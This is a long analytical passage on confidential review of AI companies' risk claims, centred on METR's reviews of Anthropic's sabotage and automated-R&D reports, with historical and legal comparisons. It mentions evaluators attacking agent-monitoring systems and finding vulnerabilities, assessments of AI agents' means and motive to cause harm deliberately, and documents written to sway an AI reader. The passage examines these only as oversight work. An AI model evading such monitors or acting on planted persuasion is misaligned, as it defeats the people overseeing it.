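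The next review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, appeared in March 2026. METR read five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version and drew on its own tests of the model. Anthropic had published the report on 11 February and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and described the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. Readers could therefore see what METR had thought of the text before and after the changes, whereas an author who shares a draft privately can fix a mistake that a colleague found without readers knowing.

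In May 2026 METR published a less favourable review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also objected that the argument overlooked an intermediate danger, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can fully automate it.

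An invented example shows why the small sample was a bigger problem than the miscount. Suppose 16 people take a survey, 15 say the model can't replace a researcher and one leaves the question blank. If the company reports 16 negative answers, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 17% of all staff would say the model can. With the correct count of 15, the limit rises only to 18%. If the missing person would have said it can, the limit rises to about 26%. The miscount alone does little harm, but even a correct count of so few people could miss a sizeable minority who disagree. METR was surveying 349 technical workers about their use of AI at around that time.

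METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It still accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release. A company can be right about a risk for reasons it hasn't given. If nobody tells it that its stated reasons were weak, it may rely on the same kind of survey for a later model that is dangerous.

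Outsiders couldn't have caught the miscount because they had only Anthropic's summary of the survey. METR says in the updated version of the review that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

METR also tried the method on several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. According to METR's description of the process, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' step-by-step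 reasoning and see non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

According to the pilot's redaction statement, apart from exceptions noted in the text, METR's conclusions did not depend on any important information that the companies had redacted. The four companies compete, so METR could see information about each that the others couldn't. The statement depends on METR's judgement of what counts as important.

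Access also lets reviewers test a company's systems by attacking them. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. Anyone with the same access could repeat such an attack, which makes its results easier to confirm than a judgement about how fast a company is progressing.

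### The November assessment

METR made that judgement on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

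Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes. Even so, METR got more access than it had expected.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team held this view. The limit to well-specified tasks is important because a task with a clear right answer is easier to measure than deciding which experiment to try next. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and many people will have seen it in that form.

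The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

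METR also estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the rate had doubled, Anthropic's pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times its old one.

In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat service, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer can set up ten experiments in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run, or find that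 none of the experiments was useful.

METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the gaps hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it.

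Readers can therefore check only part of the argument. The public benchmark analysis supports some acceleration, but is also compatible with a rate only slightly above the old one. METR settled on a factor of about two after weighing other evidence, much of which outsiders cannot examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop research from speeding up further.

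He added that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the evidence changed the reviewers' minds. That is a modest reason to take it seriously, because people are more likely to misread ambiguous evidence in favour of what they already believe, though the reviewers could still be mistaken. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. His agreement adds less than a stranger's would, because he had seen much of the same data.

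### Two versions of the August report

On the same day, METR published a review of the risk report that Anthropic had released in August. The public report had said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this in mid-August and added that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems.

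METR had also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

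The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's central estimate, and the company did privately think it might be overestimating. But a member of the public would have concluded that the speed-up was below two, and a reader of the private version that it was about two and might be higher. The sentence that made the difference wouldn't help anyone train a model. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It therefore mattered whether the figure was safely below two or about two.

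The August figure and METR's November figure also measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's earlier pace. On METR's central numbers, AI raised a pace of 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. Staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so the true factor is probably higher. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" in August and "twice the rate" in November could easily think that one of them had to be wrong.

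Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the private text and for leaving the quotation in METR's review, though it had the right to remove any non-public information. The public learned of the difference because the company allowed it, so people can't know how many similar differences a less willing company has withheld.

### The committee's request

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for a full, unredacted copy of the November assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. White said the company would not share the report or the redacted passages because the redacted information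 was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December. He also wrote that White's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition with each other ahead of public safety. As of early December, neither side appears to have published an answer to the second request.

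The first refusal is harder to explain than a refusal to a rival would be, because Members of Parliament don't train AI models. Anthropic's stated reason applies to them only if the information would reach someone who does through the committee.

The report might leak. If twenty members, clerks and advisers read it, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it secret, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them doesn't. Parliament is also an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Anthropic could add that a committee decides for itself which evidence to publish, and that parliamentary privilege would protect it from a lawsuit if it published too much. METR, by contrast, has agreed to terms and would probably lose its access if it broke them. And if one committee gets the report, legislatures in other countries will ask for it too, each adding another twenty readers.

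Even a specialist reviewer carries some of this risk. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March, and in May had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. It had already published a description of its protections, which lists outside security advice, testing at least once a year and regular checks on who has access (METR, 2026). A parliamentary office would find it hard to match these protections for a single document.

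These are good reasons for strict conditions, but they don't show that no conditions would work. The committee could send two members to read a paper copy at Anthropic's office, without phones or notes. They might repeat the general idea afterwards, but they couldn't leak a table of training figures they hadn't memorised. Or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic, could read the redacted evidence and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it. This would also answer the objection that most MPs aren't trained to interpret the data.

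The refusal is only weak evidence that Anthropic cares more about competition than safety. A company that worried only about safety would also want to keep methods for faster AI research away from less careful developers, and would be nervous about every additional reader. White gives both reasons in one sentence of the letter, without separating them. Anthropic's answer to the request for confidential access should be more informative, because Byrne has dropped the demand that conflicted most with both motives. If Anthropic offers a supervised reading, leaks were probably the main worry. If it refuses access under any conditions, people will reasonably suspect that it also wants to avoid questions from politicians who can regulate it.

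### Trusting the reviewer

Until someone else sees the evidence, the public has to rely on METR. SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the public shouldn't, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few people, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

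The point about authority is correct, and only a law or a subpoena could change it. The point about independence is harder to settle from METR's record. In May, METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that its public wording was less informative than it should have been. A reviewer that lacked independence would be unlikely to publish either criticism. But in both of its reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR agreed that the overall risk was low. A friendly reviewer would have reached that conclusion, and so would a strict one if the risk really was low, so people who can't see the evidence can't tell which kind of reviewer METR was.

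Ajeya Cotra of METR had already proposed a remedy in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for evidence transparency, the norm that reviewers publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they could form their own views on difficult scientific questions. Cotra was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks companies' claims about that risk are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that the field needs much more concrete evidence before it needs auditors.

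Cotra expects companies to learn from the evidence too. Social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to exchange detailed information in private, so they mostly learn how others handle problems such as monitoring from what each publishes, which rarely includes enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the industry could also help set safety standards. They would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, so they would probably weigh speed against risk differently. If reviewers have to show their evidence and methods, other people can tell which reviewers are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring lenient ones.

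A METR employee has some interest in this norm, since it would favour groups that do thorough work and show it. But it would also expose METR's own mistakes. Cotra admits that it can't be met perfectly, because reviewers have limited time and companies will insist on protecting their intellectual property. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or the code. She thought a careful reader could still interpret that report about as well as she could.

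That was not true of the November assessment six weeks later. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." This was partly because of the subject. Cotra hopes that when a company explains how it monitors its agents, rivals will copy the safeguard, but rivals can also copy what a company reveals about exactly how AI has sped up its research. Evidence transparency is therefore easiest to defend for safety practices and hardest for research acceleration, although the public has a strong interest in knowing about both.

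Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in November, but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all. This is reasonable, because if METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic would probably have given it much less data, and outsiders would have known only what the company chose to tell them. From the redacted report, they learned that a group with no stake in Anthropic had looked at the internal evidence and thought the rate of progress had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the redactions among the study's important limitations but still considers its central finding significant.

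The amount of redaction that reviewers accept can grow, though. A company gets much of the benefit of having a respected reviewer's name on a report whether it redacts a tenth of the evidence or nine tenths, and a reviewer who badly wants to be invited back may accept a little more each time. METR's statements about redactions give some protection against this, because anyone can compare them. In the pilot, the companies had redacted almost none of the information important to the conclusions, and in November, Anthropic had redacted most of it. The two studies addressed different questions, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic became more secretive. But nobody outside would know about the difference if METR had no right to disclose the extent of the redactions.

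### The Skipjack panel

Governments used confidential reviewers long before AI companies did, and in one case the public eventually saw the secret material. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It used a classified cipher called Skipjack, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could decode a suspect's calls, an arrangement called key escrow. Many cryptographers distrusted a cipher they couldn't examine, so the government invited five outside experts to study it in secret.

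The five were Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman. They received briefings from the NSA, reviewed the agency's own evaluation and ran some tests. In an interim report that July, they found no significant risk that anyone would discover a shortcut for breaking Skipjack. They also calculated how long the cipher would resist an attacker who tried every key. Its keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than those of the existing standard, DES, and each extra bit doubles the work. If computing costs halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. The panel added that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret.

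The interim report covered only the cipher. The panel planned to deal with the wider system in a later report, which doesn't seem to have appeared.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the key-escrow protocol. Each device sent a block of data with the encrypted message so that the police could identify the device and recover the key. The receiving device decoded a message only if this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze could test a block about every 38 milliseconds, so finding a false one that worked would take about 42 minutes on average. The user could then use the government's strong encryption to send messages the police couldn't read. The delay made the trick impractical for ordinary phone calls, but less so for email or stored files.

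Blaze had no access to the secret design. He needed a test device and a general description of how the escrow data worked.

The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within months Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found a way to attack a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling slightly faster than by trying every key. Their method didn't work on the full cipher, and nobody is known to have found a practical shortcut since, so the panel's verdict has held up well. But publication gave cryptographers an idea of how narrow the safety margin was, which the verdict couldn't, and a method they could apply to other ciphers.

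Five experts answered a hard question correctly without publishing anything an enemy could use, which is a fair point in favor of confidential review. But their report covered the cipher, and the mistake was in the escrow system around it. The owner of a secret usually has the most influence over which question the reviewers answer.

METR's reviews at Anthropic have covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, largely because those are the subjects of Anthropic's risk reports. METR has not published an assessment of whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, or of how much influence the company would lose if it were six months behind. An economist with access to the frontier memo would have to start with those questions, and the company could answer many of them without revealing any training methods.

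## Redaction, delay, sealed commitments and compelled disclosure

A company that doesn't want an economist in its offices can still release some or all of the frontier memo on its own. It can publish the memo without the sensitive passages, or publish all of it after a few years. It can also give the public a way to confirm later that nobody rewrote the text. If it does none of this, a law or a subpoena may force it to disclose some of the same material.

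### Publishing the memo with passages removed

Redaction is the simplest of these arrangements because the company can do it alone. It blacks out the training method and the senators' names and publishes the rest, so anyone can read the argument for staying at the frontier.

Critics can often still assess a plan when a figure in it is redacted. Suppose the memo redacts how many months the company leads its nearest rival by, but gives six months as the time needed to make a new model safe. A critic can reply that the plan fails if the lead is shorter than six months, and ask the company whether it is. A range such as "four to nine months" would be more useful than a redaction and would reveal little to rivals. In his challenge to the AI companies, Rob Bensinger accepted that some details might be blurred, but wanted plans much more concrete than a promise to be "particularly conscientious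 about safety" once the company had built AGI.

An author who controls the redactions can abuse them. Suppose the memo's evidence on imitation reads: "Rivals have adopted four of our nine practices, three of them before we did." The full sentence mostly counts against the strategy, but blacking out the last six words makes it support the strategy. A label such as "commercially sensitive" wouldn't warn readers about this. They need a statement from somebody who has seen both versions, like the one METR gave in its pilot with four companies.

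The best-known attempt to publish a finding without its dangerous details was later reversed. In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Health officials needed to know this was possible, but the board feared the details would help someone make such a virus. It advised the authors and journals to publish the conclusions without the data needed to repeat the work. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* describes this advice as unprecedented.

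The advice was not binding, and it depended on giving flu researchers and health officials the missing details they needed. According to a government statement reproduced by the National Academies, officials were still working on a secure way to do this. MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* recounts that the World Health Organization convened a panel of experts in February 2012, and that the panel did not support publishing only redacted papers. It preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full.

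The board met again at the end of March, in closed session. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, and saw more benefit in them for tracking the virus in the wild. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still directly help someone misuse the work, and that health agencies weren't equipped to benefit from it soon. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

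The majority and the minority agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings with people with a legitimate need for them. NSABB noted that many of the obstacles were legal. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* quotes a letter in which board member Michael Osterholm wrote that the recommendations "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript." New federal rules that spring let agencies ask researchers for voluntary redactions, classify their work or withdraw its funding. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, molecular biologist Richard Ebright welcomed the rules but objected that there would be no independent oversight of how agencies used them.

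The dispute suggests that a decision to redact can be mistaken, since most of the board changed its mind about the danger after the authors explained and revised their work. The board also concluded that researchers should identify such dangers at the start of a project, rather than when a manuscript is ready. The frontier memo's author could prepare for redaction by putting the training method in a separate annex from the first draft onward.

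The flu papers were much harder to redact than the memo in one respect. Other scientists needed the methods to check the result, and an attacker would have needed them too. Critics can evaluate the memo without knowing the training method.

### Publishing later

The WHO panel preferred full publication after a delay, which could also work for strategy. When a company files the memo, it could schedule it to become public in three years unless a named person renews the secrecy and publishes a reason. Keeping the memo secret would then require a decision rather than happen by default.

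A company can tie disclosure to an event instead of a date. It could release the list of senators after the vote, and the training method once another developer has published it. But it could pick a trigger that will never occur, such as "when competition eases", so each trigger also needs a deadline.

Releasing a 2023 memo in 2026 is too late to change the decision it supported, but readers can compare its forecasts with events, including which practices the author expected rivals to copy and by when. They can also see which objections colleagues raised and whether the leadership answered them. How much this helps depends on whether the company still relies on the same premise. If a mistaken premise would guide one large decision a year for ten years, release after two years leaves eight decisions that critics could still improve, while release after eight years, as with Sutskever's email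 about openness, leaves two.

People who read a memo after a delay also know how things turned out, so they may mistake bad luck for bad judgement. A memo that gives probabilities is easier to judge fairly. If the author put the chance of imitation at 60% and it didn't happen, that alone is weak evidence of poor reasoning. The evidence would be much stronger if only two of ten such forecasts came true.

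For decades, the US Federal Reserve has published full transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years, despite Greenspan's worry about exposing half-formed ideas. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals once they knew the transcripts would be published. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that less experienced members seemed to prepare more thoroughly but also to conform more. They judged the overall effect on the discussions to be positive. Greenspan was therefore partly right, even with a five-year delay. A company could reduce the problem by releasing memos and decisions without a record of who said what.

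The weak point of the arrangement is renewal, because a company could keep every memo secret indefinitely by renewing it every three years. To guard against this, the company could limit itself to two renewals per memo, or give the decision to a director who had no part in the plan. A company could also delete a memo before its release date, and outsiders wouldn't know unless they already knew that the memo existed.

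### Sealing a memo with a hash

Even if the company publishes on time, readers may wonder whether the text is the one its leaders read three years earlier. A sealed commitment can settle this. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common one). The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

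The company would proceed as follows:

1. It saves the final memo, m, and generates a long random string, r.
2. It joins the two and computes the hash, h = SHA-256(r ‖ m), where ‖ means "followed by".
3. It publishes h in a place that other people copy and date, such as a newspaper or a public archive.
4. On the reveal date, it publishes both m and r.
5. Anyone can repeat step 2 and check that the result matches h.

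The random string prevents guessing. If the company sealed only the sentence "We will delay the next model by N weeks", a rival could compute the hash for each N from 1 to 52 and see which one matched. A random string of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the rival would have far too many combinations to try.

To cheat, the company would have to prepare two different memos with the same hash and later reveal whichever looked better. Finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts with the best generic method. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need around ten trillion years. Somebody may still discover a shortcut, so a cautious author could publish hashes from two unrelated functions, and cheating would then require two memos that matched under both.

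Scientists made cruder sealed commitments long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled row of letters, and he explained it two years later. This let him establish that he had the idea first without revealing it to his rivals in the meantime.

A matching hash proves that the memo's exact text existed by the time the hash was published, so the company can't have improved a forecast or added a warning since. But it doesn't show whether the memo is sound, whether the leadership followed it or who wrote it. Critics also can't assess the memo until the company reveals it.

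The main way to cheat with sealed commitments is to reveal them selectively. Suppose a company seals ten independent forecasts, each with a 20% chance of being right, and later reveals only a successful one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The company could also guarantee a success by sealing two memos with opposite predictions and revealing only the correct one.

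A numbered public log would make this much harder. Each entry would give a date, a hash, a general subject and a reveal date, for example "No. 14, board memo on computing contracts, reveal by 3 March 2029". Each entry would also include the hash of the one before, so nobody could later insert or alter an entry without changing every entry after it. If the company revealed No. 14 but not No. 15, everyone would see the gap. Readers should treat an unopened entry as a failed forecast, even if the company says it has lost the random string.

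The log can't show which memos the company never entered. It would help to have a rule requiring, for example, that every strategy paper sent to the board be logged, provided that someone with access to the board's papers checked them against the log. This is a much smaller job than reviewing the papers, and a confidential reviewer could probably do it in a few days a year.

The company can also hash each paragraph separately, with a different random string for each, and then publish a hash of the list of hashes. It could later reveal the paragraph on rivals' behaviour and keep the one on the training method sealed permanently. Readers could confirm that the revealed paragraph came from the original memo, though the company would still choose which paragraphs to reveal.

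### Letting a machine read it

Critics learn nothing from a sealed memo for years. Some researchers have proposed having an AI system read the whole secret inside a protected computer and release only an agreed output, so that critics could learn something a little sooner.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for inventors and investors. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but an investor who has seen it can use it without paying. The inventor therefore shows nothing, and the two make no deal.

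The proposed remedy is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. Each side puts an AI agent inside, and the investor's agent gets a spending limit. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the agents bargain over the price. If both accept, the investor receives the idea and the inventor receives the money. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the session.

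Suppose an invention is worth $100 million with the investor's help and $40 million without it. If the inventor keeps it secret, the inventor has $40 million and the investor has nothing. In the model, the agents split the extra $60 million equally, which leaves the inventor with $70 million and the investor with $30 million.

People do break into enclaves. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among several providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the chance that one provider's breach comes to light, and C the penalty each provider pays if it does. Stealing doesn't pay as long as the value of the secret is no more than

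k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

With a penalty of $10 million and a 50% chance of detection, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $10 million. If a thief needs three providers, the limit rises to $210 million, but it falls to about $11 million if the chance of detection is only 10%. A frontier training method could be worth billions, whereas the argument for staying at the frontier would be worth very little to a thief, so an enclave could hold it more safely.

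A review of the memo would need a different design, because nobody is selling anything. Critics could submit yes-or-no questions for the machine to answer, such as whether the memo names any condition under which the company would give up its lead, or whether it considers a joint slowdown. A page of free text could reveal a training method, but twenty yes-or-no answers can carry at most 20 bits, which is far too little to describe one.

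The company could give the machine a cleaned-up memo. The enclave can prove which program ran but not whether the document is genuine, so the machine should also check the text against the hash in the public log. An author could write passages meant to sway an AI reader. Critics would also have reason to object if Anthropic chose Claude to judge Anthropic's own plan. And if the machine only answers the critics' questions, its answers will leave out any flaw they don't ask about.

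Secure enclaves may suit negotiation better than criticism. Each company could give an enclave the minimum terms on which it would accept a joint slowdown, and the enclave would output only whether the terms overlap. If they did, the companies would know that an agreement was possible without revealing those terms to each other. They could still lie about their terms, and lawyers would want to check the arrangement against competition law.

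So far this is mostly theory. Stephenson and colleagues prove their main result for agents that make no mistakes, though they find that budget caps and minimum prices preserve most of the benefit when agents err. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) examines how AI agents respond to evidence that an enclave is secure, which matters because an agent that trusts a fake enclave will give the secret away. The paper does not test the security itself. As of late 2026, no AI company appears to have let a machine reader examine its strategy on behalf of outsiders.

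### What companies must file

Everything described so far depends on the company's consent. Laws can compel disclosure without it, though most current ones give officials the fullest information and the public a shorter version.

| Material | Who reads it first | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports under California's SB 53 | Anyone | The published text, apart from redactions |
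| SB 53 summaries of risks from models used inside the company | State emergency officials who need to know | Nothing through records requests |
| SB 53 reports of serious safety incidents | State emergency officials, who may pass them to other parts of government | Anonymised yearly information, due from 2027 |
| Safety framework and model reports under the EU code | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary, where the code calls for one |
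| Prospectus for a share sale | Securities regulators | The whole prospectus |
| Documents under subpoena | The investigators or the parties to a lawsuit | Whatever reaches a hearing, a report or a court exhibit |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact a required document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A court could therefore compare the two versions later. If the developer also had to publish a hash of the full text when it made the redactions, the court could confirm that it had the original.

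Embarrassment isn't a permitted reason for redaction. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and the company is the first to judge what belongs in it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A redaction that reversed the meaning of a sentence might break that rule.

The most sensitive filing concerns models that a company uses internally, which may be stronger than anything it has released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours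 to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The office may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine.

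*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and lets public bodies verify it. To carry this out, California must still decide, among other things, how detailed the safety frameworks should be. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

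The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office their safety framework without redactions, and a report on each of their most capable models by the time that model goes on the market. They may redact the reports only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries when these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The officials who receive the full documents have a legal duty to protect trade secrets. The code therefore gives regulators more information than it gives the public, as California's internal-use summaries do.

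California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. These are proposals, but the governor has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

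None of these rules makes a company explain, even to officials, why it should be at the frontier at all.

### Employees who report a danger

Whistleblower law lets an employee take a document to someone her employer didn't choose. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her or a qualifying colleague who can investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter.

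These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other staff can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

The author of the frontier memo would get little help from any of this. She is a strategist, so she may not qualify, and a doubt about whether rivals copy careful companies isn't evidence of a specific danger or a crime. Even if she did qualify, the economist isn't on the list of people she may tell. Federal trade secret law lets her show secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. These limits are sensible for a system meant to catch wrongdoing, and a sincere strategic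 mistake is usually legal.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about important risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, called an S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It filed a public version on 26 October and amended it several times in November.

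*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when AI's contribution to research helps produce two years of normal progress in one. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

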